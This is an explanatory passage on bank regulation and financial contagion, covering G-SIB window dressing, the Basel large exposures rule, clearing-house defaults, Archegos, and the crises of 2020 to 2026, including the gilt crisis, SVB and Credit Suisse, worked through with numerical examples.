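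In Haldane and Madouros's comparison, the market value of equity predicted large-bank failures better than either of the two regulatory ratios. This supports the main input to SRISK, though it shows which banks were likely to fail, not which failures would do the most harm. When markets are calm and share prices are high, both measures tend to look reassuring, even if banks are taking on more risk. The Basel Committee chose its 13 indicators because it considered them more robust than models or a few market prices. They are slower and cruder, but a bank's surcharge doesn't change with investor sentiment.

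### Shrinking for the end of the year

Most of the indicators depend on a bank's position on one date, usually December 31. Suppose a bank scores 435, and its capital requirement would be half a percentage point lower if it scored 429. Derivatives make up one-fifteenth of the score, so to lower its score by 6 points, the bank needs to lower its derivatives indicator by 90. If it has 9% of all the derivatives in the sample, that indicator is 900 points, and cutting its derivatives by roughly a tenth would be enough. It could rebuild the position in January and have a lower surcharge for a year, though it was just as important to the system the rest of the year.

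The Basel Committee found evidence that banks do this, including large adjustments around the end of the year, particularly in derivatives, according to FX Markets' *Basel Committee prepares crackdown on bank 'window dressing'*. The Committee's researchers attributed about half of some year-end declines to G-SIBs managing their scores. Such estimates have to separate this from ordinary seasonal changes, such as clients trading less over the holidays. Three industry groups, GFMA, IIF and ISDA, replied that the evidence was not robust. Banks have an interest in saying so, and they also have an obvious financial reason to shrink.

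In March 2024 the Committee proposed that banks report averages over the year instead of year-end values, as Regulation Tomorrow (2024) reported, so shrinking for a few days would barely affect the score. The standard in force in August 2026 still dated from 2021, although some national regulators had acted on their own.

Window dressing also affects firms that borrow from the banks. If several G-SIBs cut their repo lending in the same week, hedge funds and other borrowers may struggle to renew their loans. Averaging might make the end of the year calmer, but *Basel war on window-dressing may smooth liquidity, at a price* warns that it could reduce how much banks are willing to lend. A bank that can no longer avoid the surcharge by shrinking in December may stay smaller all year, which is partly the surcharge's purpose.

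## Exposure limits and central clearing since 2010

The Basel capital formula adds no charge when a bank lends heavily to one customer. The Basel Committee has had a separate standard on such lending since 1991, according to the law firm A&O Shearman. The committee issued a new version in 2014, which took effect in January 2019, according to *Large exposures standard* (2022), a summary by the BIS's training arm, the FSI.

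### The large exposures rule

The Basel Committee's *Large exposures* caps a bank's exposure to any one counterparty, or group of connected counterparties, at 25% of its Tier 1 capital. The cap is 15% between two G-SIBs. The invented G-SIB in the previous section has Tier 1 capital of 110, so it can have at most 27.5 at risk with one company and 16.5 with another G-SIB. Losing the whole 27.5 would lower its CET1 ratio from 9.5% to about 6.8%, so it would have to restrict its dividends but could stay open.

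Two counterparties are connected if one controls the other, or if financial trouble at one would probably cause trouble at the other. This could happen if one gets at least half its income from the other, or if both depend on the same lender and could not replace it. Banks must look for such economic ties whenever their exposure to a counterparty is above 5% of Tier 1 capital. The rule therefore covers some exposures that a bank's own customers have in common, but not those the bank shares with its rivals.

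To measure its exposure to a counterparty, a bank adds up its loans to the counterparty, the counterparty's bonds and shares it owns, at least 10% of any credit it has promised but not yet paid out, and an estimate of what the counterparty might owe on derivatives. Cash and securities held as collateral can reduce the total, but houses and factories can't. If a third party guarantees a loan, the bank counts the loan as exposure to the guarantor. Under this rule, a bank that bought protection on its CDOs from AIG would generally have had to count it as exposure to AIG, which could not have exceeded a quarter of the bank's capital. But the rule would not have limited the total amount of protection AIG sold.

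The largest exemption is for government debt. A bank can own any amount of bonds issued by its own government or a foreign one. If the invented bank held 300 in one government's bonds and lost 40% on them, it would lose 120, more than its Tier 1 capital. Greek banks were in this position in 2011, and the limit would still allow it. A practical reason for the exemption is that banks need government bonds to meet the liquidity coverage ratio, and a tight cap would make that hard. Banks must still report to their supervisors any exempt exposure of 10% of Tier 1 capital or more.

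Loans between banks that last less than a day are also exempt, because a limit might disrupt payments. Herstatt's counterparties lost money on this kind of exposure in 1974. The third big exemption is for trades that go through an approved central counterparty.

The Committee also accepts that supervisors may have to tolerate breaches of the interbank limit in a crisis, because forcing banks to lend less to each other could worsen it. National versions of the rule vary a little. In December 2025 the Committee rated Britain's version "largely compliant", its second-best grade, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Basel Committee Finds United Kingdom Largely Compliant with Net Stable Funding Ratio* (2025).

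### Following the payments

A small network shows what an exposure limit can and cannot do. *Systemic Risk in Financial Systems* (Eisenberg and Noe, 2001) shows how to calculate payments when each firm's ability to pay depends on what others pay it. Each firm pays its debts in full if it can. Otherwise, it pays out everything it has, and its owners get nothing. In the examples here, its creditors share the money in proportion to their claims.

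Suppose A owes B 10 but has only 4. B has 3 of its own and owes C 8. A pays B 4, so B has only 7 to pay C and defaults. C loses 1, although it never dealt with A.

Suppose a limit stops B from lending A more than 6. B lends the other 4 to D, and A borrows the other 4 elsewhere. A still owes 10 and has 4, so it pays its creditors 40% of what it owes them.

| Case | B's own money | A pays B | D pays B | B has in total | B owes |
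|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit, A fails | 3 | 4 | – | 7 | 8 |
| Limit, A fails | 3 | 2.4 | 4 | 9.4 | 8 |
| Limit, A and D both fail | 3 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 7 | 8 |

With the limit, B survives the failure of A. But the same shock could also hit D, for example if A and D had both lent against houses in the same town, even if they owed each other nothing. If D also pays only 40%, B has 7 again and defaults, despite having complied with the limit throughout. The limit also doesn't reduce the total loss from A's failure. A's creditors lose 6 in every case, and the limit only moves 2.4 of that from B to someone else.

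So far the debts run in one direction, from A to B to C. Debts between real banks often run in circles, and Eisenberg and Noe's method is useful for these cases. The case without a limit becomes circular if 3 of A's 4 is money that C owes it. In this example, C has only what B pays it, and it owes another 5 to its depositors, who rank equally with A.

When B pays C 7 instead of 8, C can't pay A in full. A then pays B less than 4, B pays C less than 7, and C pays A even less. The reductions shrink with each round, and the payments settle at 3.4 from A, 6.4 from B and 6.4 from C. Eisenberg and Noe proved that a consistent set of payments always exists and that under mild conditions there is only one. A supervisor who knew all the debts could therefore calculate who would fail, though a full list is hard to get in practice.

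### Small shocks and large ones

An exposure limit tends to give each bank more counterparties and less exposure to each. *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi, 2015) shows that this can make the system safer or more fragile, depending on the size of the losses.

Imagine ten banks with large debts to one another. Each would have 1 to spare after paying everyone it owes, and each must pay its depositors before it pays other banks. One bank then suffers a loss on its investments. In a ring, each bank owes money to only one other bank. In a complete network, each bank owes the same amount to all nine others. A third possibility is two complete groups of five, with no debts between the groups. The table shows how many banks fail:

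| Loss at the first bank | Ring | Complete network | Two groups of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| 13 | 10 | 10 | 5 |

When the loss is 7, the first bank absorbs 1 and pays 6 less than it owes. In the complete network, nine banks share that shortfall and lose about 0.67 each, which they can afford. In the ring, a single bank loses the whole 6. It absorbs 1 and passes on 5 to the next bank, which passes on 4, and so on until the shortfall runs out.

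The ten banks have 10 to spare in total. Once the loss is larger than that, sharing it no longer helps, and the complete network does as badly as the ring. Splitting the banks into two groups saves five of them, because the loss can't spread to the second group. But depositors then lose more, 8 instead of 3 in the last row. Whether the separation is worthwhile therefore depends on who insures the depositors and how much damage a bank failure does.

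Acemoglu and colleagues also found that if all the debts between banks grow by the same factor, the system becomes more fragile, however the banks are connected. A bank can respond to an exposure limit by lending less to other banks overall, which should make the system safer. It can also lend the same amount to more banks, which makes the system better at handling small losses and possibly worse at handling very large ones. The Basel rule allows either response because it caps each exposure but not their total.

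The model leaves out runs and takes the banks' debts to one another as given. Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi's 2013 working paper with the same title let banks choose whom to lend to, and found that their choices could be bad for the system, because a bank considers how its failure would affect its own creditors but not those creditors' creditors. *Systemic Risk in Financial Networks* (2020), a survey of this research, describes the same trade-off between sharing risks and spreading them in several other models, although the details depend on the kind of contract that links the banks. The qualitative result therefore looks fairly solid, but it doesn't show how connected real banks should be.

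### Margin and the central counterparty

A lender knows roughly how much it could lose on a loan. The possible loss on a derivative is harder to estimate, because two firms that bet on the price of oil may owe each other nothing today and a great deal next week. To keep these debts small, the firm that loses money on the day's price change pays the other straight away, a payment called variation margin. Firms also post initial margin, a deposit to cover further losses if they stop paying and the other side needs a few days to replace the trade. If a firm has posted 8 and its position loses a further 11 before the trade is replaced, the other side is short by 3.

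A central counterparty, or clearing house, becomes the buyer to every seller and the seller to every buyer. Its trades offset each other, so it loses nothing when prices change as long as all its members pay. If a member fails, the clearing house has to pay the firms on the other side and dispose of the failed member's trades, usually by auction. An EU law of 2012 required central clearing for many derivatives that firms had previously traded directly with each other, according to *Warning and administrative fine* (2021), a decision by Sweden's financial regulator, Finansinspektionen.

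Losses from a failed member fall on different people in a fixed order:

1. The failed member's margin goes first.
2. Next comes the failed member's share of the default fund, a pool that all members pay into.
3. The clearing house then loses a slice of its own capital, which gives it a reason to ask for enough margin.
4. The surviving members lose their shares of the default fund.
5. After that, the clearing house may use more of its own capital and ask the surviving members for more money.

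Lehman's bankruptcy was a good test of this system. The BIS's *Two defaults at CCPs, 10 years apart* (2018) describes how a London clearing house handled 66,390 of Lehman's interest rate swaps, with a total notional value of $9 trillion. The clearing house used only about a third of Lehman's margin, and no other member lost anything. All but one of Lehman's other clearing houses also closed or moved its trades within weeks without running out of its collateral.

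### The Nasdaq Clearing default of 2018

Einar Aas, a Norwegian trader, bet that Nordic and German electricity prices would move closer together, the same type of trade that LTCM had made with bonds. He traded through Nasdaq Clearing, a Swedish clearing house, and was the only private individual among the members of its commodity market.

On September 10, 2018, after new weather forecasts and a change in German carbon policy, the gap between the two prices widened by €5.56. The largest daily change since 2011 had been €1.60, and Nasdaq's margin for the trade covered a change of about €4, according to Nasdaq Clearing's *Further information regarding Member Default* (2018). Aas could not fully meet a margin call that day, and Nasdaq declared him in default at 8:20 the next morning.

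Nasdaq invited four of the market's 166 members to bid for Aas's trades. It kept the auction closed to avoid moving prices further against it, though more bidders might have offered a better price. The sale left a loss of €114 million beyond Aas's collateral. Nasdaq's own capital covered the first €7 million, and the other members' default fund covered the remaining €107 million, according to the industry group FIA. Most members had probably never knowingly traded with Aas. They had until the following Monday to refill the fund or go into default themselves, as Solsvik and Karagiannopoulos reported in *Nasdaq's Nordic clearing buffer almost fully restored after power trader's default*. Each had to pay in about 68% of its previous contribution, and all did.

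The system worked in that everyone on the other side of Aas's trades got paid, but the margin should have been larger. It covered more than twice the worst daily move in seven years, which might have been enough for a small position. The BIS points out that Nasdaq had halved the margin because German and Nordic prices usually moved together, and had charged nothing extra for the size of the position, which made up a large part of a shrinking market. Any sale by Nasdaq was bound to push the price against it. Lehman's swap portfolio was far larger, but it was fairly balanced and part of a much bigger market.

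The default fund had become large enough to cover the loss only shortly before Aas defaulted. Reuters' *High stakes* (2018) reported that the fund had been €74 million in March, and that Nasdaq raised it to €133 million in June and €166 million on September 1. At its March size, the same loss would have used up the fund and Nasdaq's next layer of capital, worth about €19 million, and reached a fund shared with its other markets. The Norwegian regulator, which set position limits for these contracts, confirmed that Aas was within them when he defaulted.

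Finansinspektionen later fined Nasdaq Clearing 300 million kronor, partly because its entry requirements did not ensure that members had enough money. A Stockholm court upheld the fine, according to PostTrade 360. In November 2018, Nasdaq told the regulator about an error it had found in its margin calculations, but Finansinspektionen (2021) said it had not established any link between that error and the losses of 2018. In a separate case, Finansinspektionen's *Investigation concerning risk management* (2021) found weaknesses in how Nasdaq calculated margins and set the size of its default fund. The regulator closed that case after Nasdaq presented a plan to fix them.

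### Many firms, few clearing houses

Central clearing replaces many exposures between pairs of firms with large exposures to a few clearing houses. This simplifies the network and lets a clearing house see all of a member's trades in the market it clears, which nobody could do with AIG. It also means that a clearing house must not fail. The large exposures rule doesn't limit this concentration because it exempts approved clearing houses, an exemption that would be hard to avoid while the law requires firms to use them.

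The default fund spreads contagion because it passes one member's losses to the rest. Nasdaq's members were able to absorb a loss of €107 million in a quiet month. If a large bank failed in a crisis, several clearing houses might hold auctions and ask their members for money at the same time, and many of the surviving banks would belong to more than one.

Margin requirements can also spread financial stress. Clearing houses require more margin when prices become volatile, which is when cash is hardest to find, and margin calls strained many firms in 2020 and 2022. Nasdaq raised its margins just after the default, while its members were refilling the fund. Higher margins in calm times would reduce these sudden increases, but they make trading more expensive, and a clearing house that charges them may lose business to competitors with lower margins.

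### Archegos

Archegos Capital Management, which invested the fortune of Bill Hwang, a former hedge fund manager, made most of its bets outside any clearing house, using swaps with several banks. In these swaps, the bank pays the client any gain on a share and the client pays the bank any loss. The bank normally buys the share to protect itself, so it is safe unless the share falls and the client can't pay. The bank then has to sell the share for less than it paid.

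Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021), which the bank's directors commissioned from a law firm, describes the bank's dealings with Archegos in detail. Until 2019, Archegos posted initial margin of about 20% on its swaps. It then told Credit Suisse that a competitor required less margin, and the bank cut the rate to 7.5%.

The margin was also fixed in dollars when each swap began. On shares worth $100, Archegos would post $7.50. If the shares doubled, that $7.50 was less than 4% of the position, and the bank had to pay Archegos its $100 gain, which Archegos could use to make more bets. In 2020 the bank's engineers proposed a $150,000 software change that would have let it raise these margins regularly, but nobody approved it, according to *Archegos report details margin failings at Credit Suisse*.

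Credit Suisse set limits on its exposure to Archegos but did not enforce them. One capped the bank's potential loss, by a standard estimate, at $20 million, but by August 2020 the estimate was about $530 million. Another capped the loss in a market crash at $250 million, and the bank exceeded it almost every week from July 2020. Managers responded by switching to a milder crash scenario and later raised both limits. In February 2021 staff calculated that applying the margin rules for Archegos's ordinary share purchases to its swaps would require another $3 billion. The bank proposed less strict terms that would require about $1.3 billion, and Archegos did not reply. While waiting for an answer, between March 11 and 19, Credit Suisse returned $2.4 billion of margin at Archegos's request.

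During the week of March 22, shares in ViacomCBS and other companies Archegos had bet on fell sharply. On March 25 Archegos told its banks jointly that it held $120 billion in positions and had only $9 billion to $10 billion of its own money left. Earlier that month, Credit Suisse had known of about $20 billion in positions on its own books, roughly a sixth of the total. Archegos asked the banks to wait while it sold slowly. They refused, and Credit Suisse began selling the next day. By then each bank had a reason to sell before the others did. Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion, the most of any bank, and the Japanese bank Nomura lost nearly $3 billion, according to The Trade's *Scathing report highlights internal failures relating to Archegos at Credit Suisse*.

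No bank could see Archegos's whole position, and according to Credit Suisse's report, Archegos probably deceived the bank about the position's size. This is often given as the reason for the losses, but it doesn't explain why Credit Suisse lost so much, because the bank knew that its own share was too large and that Archegos might need up to a month to sell everything. One of its analysts had also worked out that other banks probably held the same positions, and that if they all raised their margins, Archegos might have to sell.

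A bank that enforced its limits would have been safer, but the system might not have been. When the risk department suggested asking for another $1 billion, the managers who dealt with Archegos objected that this was "pretty much asking them to move their business." They may well have been right. The Basel rule would let six banks with capital of 100 each have an exposure of 25 to the same client, or 150 in total, without having to know about each other's exposures. Limiting the total would require someone to collect the positions from all the banks, as a clearing house does for its own market.

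The banks' capital absorbed the losses. In April, Credit Suisse issued new shares worth 1.7 billion Swiss francs to keep its capital ratio from falling below 13% (Fortune, 2021).

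## The shocks since 2020

When the pandemic began, banks had much more capital and cash than in 2007. But investment funds, insurers, pension funds and other non-banks owned almost half of the world's financial assets, up from 42% in 2008. According to the Financial Stability Board's *Holistic Review of the March Market Turmoil* (2020), banks and clearing houses absorbed the shock, helped by the post-2008 reforms. The trouble came in markets for government bonds and short-term debt, which investors had considered safe.

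### March 2020

In late February 2020 investors sold shares and bought government bonds, as they usually do when frightened. In mid-March they began to sell government bonds too, because they wanted cash. American shares fell 12% on March 16, their worst day since 1987. Even US Treasury bonds became hard to sell. For ten-year Treasuries, market depth, the amount that traders are ready to buy or sell near the current price, fell 93% from its February average.

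In March 2020, foreign investors sold almost $300 billion more Treasuries than they bought. Central banks and other official institutions accounted for about a fifth of these net sales, and some of them probably needed dollars for banks and companies at home. Hedge funds also closed almost $90 billion of basis trades, which are bets that the prices of a bond and a futures contract on it will converge.

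Suppose a fund has 2 of its own money, borrows 98 through repos and buys Treasuries for 100. It also sells futures, which fix the price at which it will hand over the bonds later. If the fund earns 0.2 after interest, it makes 10% on its own money, whether bond prices rise or fall. But if the bonds fall by 3 and the futures by only 2, the fund loses 1, half its money, and is left with bonds worth 97. If its lenders insist that it fund 2% of the bonds itself, its remaining 1 is enough to hold only 50, so it has to sell 47. LTCM had the same problem in 1998.

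Dealers, mostly large banks that trade bonds, normally buy when others need to sell. In March 2020 they already held a lot of bonds, and companies were also drawing on their bank credit lines. The leverage ratio may have made dealers even less able to buy, because a bank at its limit needs as much extra capital to buy a Treasury as to make a risky loan. This is a real drawback of the rule, although the Financial Stability Board could not separate its effect from the banks' own caution. The United States and Canada temporarily left government bonds out of the ratio.

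Investors also withdrew from the money market funds that lend to banks and companies, as they had in 2008. The markets for commercial paper and for similar debt issued by banks shut down for several days. Clearing houses kept operating but asked for more margin, in some cases more than twice as much. The increase was only 2–3% of the cash that banks had available, so it probably mattered most to firms that had not planned for it.

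Central banks ended the panic. G7 central banks expanded their assets by $7 trillion in eight months, compared with about $3 trillion in the year after Lehman's bankruptcy. Purchases of bonds and other assets made up about 65% of the increase. Promises to buy assets also helped. The gap between companies' and the government's borrowing rates began to narrow on March 23, when the Federal Reserve said it would buy corporate bonds, although it did not start buying them in the market until May 12.

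The Financial Stability Board thinks it highly likely that the stress would have become much worse without this support. It also warns that investors may now take less care to keep cash because they expect central banks to step in again. The banks entered the crisis stronger, but governments and central banks also supported their borrowers and the markets they relied on, so their survival is weaker evidence for the new capital rules than it would have been without that help.

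### Permission to use the buffers

In 2020 supervisors encouraged banks to run down their Basel III buffers and keep lending. Berrospide, Gupta and Seay, in *The Usability of Bank Capital Buffers and Credit Supply Shocks at SMEs*, used confidential data on individual loans to see whether American banks did so. None let its capital fall into the buffers. Banks that entered the pandemic with capital only slightly above the buffers cut the growth of their lending to smaller companies by about 10 percentage points a year more than other banks did.

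Weaker demand for loans could explain such a gap, so Berrospide and colleagues compared companies of similar size in the same industry and county. They also looked at companies whose credit lines happened to expire at the height of the pandemic, on dates set years earlier. Banks close to their buffers cut lending to these companies too. The companies were mostly profitable and had modest debts, so the banks seem to have been reluctant to lend. The study covers only loans of at least $1 million, so it provides little evidence about the smallest firms.

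Abad and Garcia Pascual (2022) explain why a bank might refuse to use its buffers. If investors expect the bank to rebuild its buffers later, using them creates a capital shortage that lowers its share price. The profit on the extra loans would have to outweigh this cost, and in their model it rarely does.

Lowering capital requirements seems to work better than letting banks fall below them. The Basel Committee's *Buffer usability and cyclicality in the Basel framework* (2022) reports that temporary cuts in capital requirements supported lending during the pandemic. A bank with a CET1 ratio of 9.5% and a requirement of 9%, including buffers, can lose half a percentage point before it faces limits on dividends. If its supervisor lowers the requirement to 8%, it can lose 1.5 points. The evidence is weaker for the countercyclical buffer, probably because few countries had built one up. The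 Committee also stresses that the effects of capital rules are hard to separate from those of other government support.

Banks also seem reluctant to let their liquidity coverage ratio fall below 100%. In March 2020, banks in a few countries acted to keep it above that level, although this did not make the stress worse. Central banks supplied cash so quickly that nobody learned what banks would have done in a longer squeeze.

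### The gilt crisis of 2022

British pension schemes were at the centre of the next run on government bonds. Many had promised to pay fixed pensions for decades, and a scheme needs more money today to keep that promise when long-term interest rates fall. It can protect itself with long-term gilts (British government bonds), which rise in price when rates fall. But many schemes also wanted to own shares, which usually earn more. Liability-driven investment (LDI) funds let them do both by borrowing to buy extra gilts.

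Suppose some pension schemes put 30 into an LDI fund, which borrows 60 and buys gilts worth 90, so its leverage is 3. On September 23, 2022, the British government announced an economic plan that investors disliked, and gilt prices began to fall. By the morning of September 28, the yield on 30-year gilts, which is the annual return a buyer would get, had risen by 1.3 percentage points. According to *Thirteen days in October* (Hauser, 2022), this was twice the rise of spring 2020 and three times any other move over a similar period.

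A 30-year bond that pays 3.7 a year and costs 100 falls in price to about 80 if its yield rises from 3.7% to 5%. After that fall, the invented fund's gilts are worth 72. The fund still owes 60, so its capital is down to 12 and its leverage has doubled to 6. To bring leverage back to 3, it can get another 12 from the pension schemes or sell gilts worth 36, half its holdings.

Most schemes could afford to pay, and the fall in gilt prices had made them better off. Hauser cites an index of British schemes whose assets fell by 20% between the end of 2021 and September 2022, while the value of the pensions they owed fell by 36%. Their surplus almost tripled. But there were many schemes, and they were too slow to pay money into the funds. On the evening of Tuesday, September 27, fund managers decided they would have to sell.

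The Bank of England feared a fire sale. Jon Cunliffe, a deputy governor, wrote in a letter to Parliament that the funds might have to sell at least £50 billion of long-term gilts in a short time, in a market that normally traded £12 billion a day (Cunliffe, 2022). The yield on 30-year gilts rose by 0.67 percentage points during that Tuesday alone.

The Bank would have preferred to lend to the funds, but more debt would not have helped them, and they had little collateral left. On Wednesday it offered to buy long-term gilts instead. It had voted only six days earlier to start selling gilts to fight inflation, so it had to make clear that the purchases were separate and temporary. It gave the funds until October 14 to raise money, and refused offers at prices it considered too high. On October 10 it doubled its purchase limit per auction to £10 billion, as Cunliffe reported in a second letter.

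The Bank bought £19.3 billion of gilts, much less than some had expected, and three-quarters of that in the final week. The Treasury agreed to cover any losses. The Bank had sold all of them by January 2023, according to the Bank of England's *Financial stability buy/sell tools*. A central bank can therefore stop a fire sale with a fairly small purchase if the sellers are solvent and use the time to get more capital. It is harder to say how well this would work for funds whose owners have no money to add.

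British regulators later set a minimum standard of resilience for LDI funds, so that they would have enough money in place before yields rose. If the schemes in the invented example had put in 45 and the fund had borrowed only 45, the same fall in prices would have left the fund with capital of 27 and gilts of 72. Its leverage would have been about 2.7, and it would not have had to sell anything. The drawback is that the schemes would have had 15 less to invest in shares, even in calm times.

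### Silicon Valley Bank

Rising interest rates also hurt American banks that owned long-term bonds. One of them, Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), mostly served technology start-ups and their investors. It tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 as its customers deposited the money they had raised, and it put much of that money into government bonds and government-backed mortgage securities. Borrowers were very unlikely to default on these, but the main part of the portfolio had a duration of 6.2 years, so its value would fall by roughly 6% for each percentage point that interest rates rose.

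Accounting rules let a bank value a bond at its original cost if the bank intends to hold it to maturity. SVB classed 78% of its securities this way, so most of its losses did not show up in its capital. In a footnote to a December 2022 memo on how well SVB would cope with a recession, its supervisors reported unrealised losses of $13.4 billion on $124 billion of securities, against Tier 1 capital of $16.9 billion (Federal Reserve, 2022). If SVB had sold all the securities then, it would have lost about four-fifths of that capital before tax.

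SVB nevertheless looked stronger than its peers on the main capital measure, as figures in the Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank* show:

| End of 2022 | SVB | Other large American banks |
|---|---|---|
| CET1 ratio | 12% | 10% |
| Securities as a share of assets | 55% | 25% |
| Uninsured deposits as a share of deposits | 94% | 41% |

The comparison leaves out the very largest banks. SVB's losses were dangerous because of its uninsured deposits, shown in the bottom row. A fully insured depositor has little reason to care about a bank's bonds, but almost all of SVB's deposits were above the insurance limit. Its customers also knew each other and often had the same investors.

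On March 8, 2023, SVB announced that it had sold $21 billion of bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and planned to raise $2.25 billion from shareholders. The next day customers withdrew over $40 billion, about a quarter of all deposits. SVB expected customers to withdraw another $100 billion on March 10, but regulators closed it that morning. For comparison, the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* gives estimated withdrawals of $10 billion over eight days at Wachovia in 2008 and $19 billion over 16 days at Washington Mutual.

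Two days later, the US government promised to protect every depositor at SVB and at Signature Bank, which had also failed. The Federal Reserve offered other banks loans against their bonds at face value, so they would not have to sell the bonds at a loss. SVB was not a G-SIB, but officials evidently feared that its failure would spread to other banks with uninsured depositors and bonds that had lost value.

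SVB's managers had made things worse by removing hedges that would have gained value as rates rose, and by switching to milder assumptions when the bank failed its own liquidity stress tests in 2022. The bank also had 31 unresolved findings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks.

### Would stricter rules have saved it?

In 2018 Congress passed a law that led to lighter rules for banks of SVB's size. The Federal Reserve's review lists this among four causes of the bank's failure, along with bad management and slow supervision. Paul Kupiec (2023) argued in Senate testimony that the law had nothing to do with the failure, because anyone could see from SVB's public reports that it was probably insolvent at market prices.

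SVB had never taken the Federal Reserve's stress test, because it had only recently grown large enough and banks of its size took the test only every two years. The test would probably not have helped anyway. Its main scenario in 2022 assumed that Treasury rates would fall, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank, and P.L. 115-174*. SVB's bonds would have gained value in that scenario. The test was built around a recession like the last one, but inflation caused the rise in rates that hurt SVB.

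SVB was also exempt from the liquidity coverage ratio. The Federal Reserve calculated that SVB's ratio under a reduced version of the rule would have been 102.5% at the end of February 2023, just above the usual minimum. The full ratio would have been stricter, but it would not have covered the run. The Basel version assumes that companies withdraw 40% of their uninsured deposits within 30 days, whereas SVB expected to lose about 85% of all its deposits in two days. The full rule might still have helped by making the bank own shorter-term bonds and publish its ratio.

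Kupiec is right that nobody needed a complicated test to find the losses. But the memo shows that supervisors already knew about them and did not force the bank to act in time. The Federal Reserve's best argument, that the change in policy after 2018 made supervisors less assertive, is plausible but hard to measure. Supervisors had also rated SVB's liquidity as strong as late as May 2021. The simplest rule that would have made a difference would deduct losses on bonds from capital. Investors would then have seen the problem in 2022, while SVB still had time to raise money.

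### Credit Suisse

Credit Suisse, by contrast, was a G-SIB subject to the full Basel standards, and it had survived the Archegos loss two years before. Al Arabiya's *Credit Suisse crisis shows lessons to learn Swiss watchdog says* (2023) reported that the bank met all its capital and liquidity requirements until days before its rescue. In mid-March 2023, its Tier 1 capital ratio was still 14%, against a minimum of 10%, according to Swiss National Bank figures in finews' *AT1 Drama*.

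Credit Suisse's clients left because they no longer trusted it. FINMA (2023), the Swiss regulator, blames repeated scandals, management errors and a strategy that the bank never carried out properly. Large withdrawals then put it at risk of immediate insolvency. Capital covers losses, but it does not stop wealthy clients from leaving a bank that keeps getting into trouble for a safer one. Once enough clients have left, the bank also loses the fees it needs in order to recover.

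On March 19, 2023, the Swiss authorities arranged for UBS to buy Credit Suisse, its smaller rival, for $3.25 billion. Switzerland's president told parliament that Credit Suisse would otherwise, "in all likelihood", have defaulted (Malay Mail (2023)). The state also guaranteed emergency loans to the bank.

Credit Suisse's capital ratio was less solid than it looked because FINMA had relaxed some of the bank's requirements from 2017 through an adjustment called a regulatory filter. *Swiss report fingers Finma on Credit Suisse capital ratio* says a parliamentary inquiry concluded that the bank would have breached its minimum in 2022 without the filter. The inquiry still attributed the crisis mainly to years of mismanagement. In the Swiss Parliament's *Lessons from the Credit Suisse crisis* (2024), it criticised the regulator but found no misconduct by the authorities that caused the failure.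 Stricter capital requirements might have forced the bank to address its problems sooner, but it is less clear that they would have stopped clients from leaving.

FINMA also cancelled all of Credit Suisse's additional Tier 1 (AT1) bonds. These bonds were supposed to absorb losses automatically if the bank's capital ratio fell to 7%, but the ratio was still twice that. The contracts had a second trigger, a "viability event", which included extraordinary government support. In a statement quoted in investingLive's *One for the 'Small-print-bros'*, FINMA said the state-backed loans had met this condition. Holders of Tier 2 bonds lost nothing in the write-down, according to FX News Group's *FINMA provides info about write-down of Credit Suisse AT1 capital instruments*.

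Shareholders normally lose everything before bondholders lose anything, but in the Credit Suisse rescue shareholders shared $3.25 billion and the AT1 bondholders got nothing. Some of the bondholders went to court. The case depended partly on the wording of the bonds, which the court found defined a viability event more narrowly than Swiss law did (finews' *What the AT1 Ruling Reveals About the Credit Suisse Rescue*).

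The bonds were also meant to help a bank while it was still open. Credit Suisse could have stopped paying interest on them or delayed repaying them past the first permitted date. It kept paying interest and repaid them as early as it could, presumably because doing otherwise would have alarmed investors. Banks had avoided using their capital buffers in 2020 for much the same reason. The bonds did reduce the cost of the rescue, but only after the run had made a rescue necessary.

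### Private credit and the markets of 2026

Private credit funds lend directly to companies, often ones with a lot of debt. Since they raise money from investors rather than depositors, they can wait for a loan to be repaid, and most are less exposed to runs than banks. Funds that let investors withdraw regularly are more exposed.

At the end of 2025 several companies with ties to the industry collapsed, three of them prominent. Investors worried about how carefully the funds had lent and how much banks had lent to the funds. They also worried that artificial intelligence would damage the software companies that some funds had lent to heavily. By March 2026, funds run by BlackRock, Blackstone and Blue Owl had limited withdrawals after a surge in requests, according to City AM's *Bank of England rebuffs calls to speed up ‘shadow banking’ stress test*. Shares in Blackstone and Blue Owl had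 fallen by about 40% since the start of the year.

Limits on withdrawals can slow a run on a fund, but they can also help start one. Suppose a fund owns loans worth 100 and pays out at most 5 each quarter. If investors ask for 12, they get 5 and have to wait for the other 7. The fund avoids a fire sale that would hurt the investors who stay. But investors who expect a limit have a reason to ask for money early and to ask for more than they need. According to the Financial Stability Board, the prospect of similar limits may have increased withdrawals from some funds in March 2020.

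By November 2026, war in the Middle East had raised energy prices and interest rates, and investors kept changing their minds about the future profits of AI companies. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) found that known weaknesses had amplified some market moves, but that the stress had not spread much between markets. In the clearest example, hedge funds that had borrowed to buy French government debt seem to have sold it, which pushed up French yields but had little effect on gilts.

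This is mildly encouraging, though the markets had not faced anything like March 2020. Hedge funds still had high leverage by historical standards, and the Bank warned that forced sales in a severe crisis could pass losses back to the banks that lend to the funds. It also saw AI companies' complex borrowing as a growing link between markets. The Bank knows less about private credit, and the results of its first exercise on private markets are due in early 2027.

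### Speed, common positions and the reach of the rules

The runs of 2022 and 2023 were faster than the remedies. SVB failed two days after announcing a plan to raise capital. Liability-driven investment (LDI) funds could not get money from their owners within a week, even though the owners were willing and able to pay. In a fast run, a firm can rely only on the capital and cash it already has, unless a central bank steps in. It is therefore important to set capital and liquidity requirements well in advance, and harder for central banks to refuse help.

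Most of the damage came from many firms or people being in the same position. Hedge funds held the same basis trades in 2020, several banks financed the same shares for Archegos in 2021, and LDI funds held the same gilts in 2022. SVB's depositors earned their money in one industry and heard the same warnings. Exposure limits would have done little about any of this. Credit Suisse is the exception, since its worst problems were specific to the bank.

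The claim that stress now starts outside the bank rules fits money market funds, hedge funds, LDI funds and private credit, but not Credit Suisse. It partly fits SVB, a bank that was exempt from some of the rules and whose main risk the other rules barely measured. In every case except private credit, public authorities had to lend, buy assets or provide guarantees within days.

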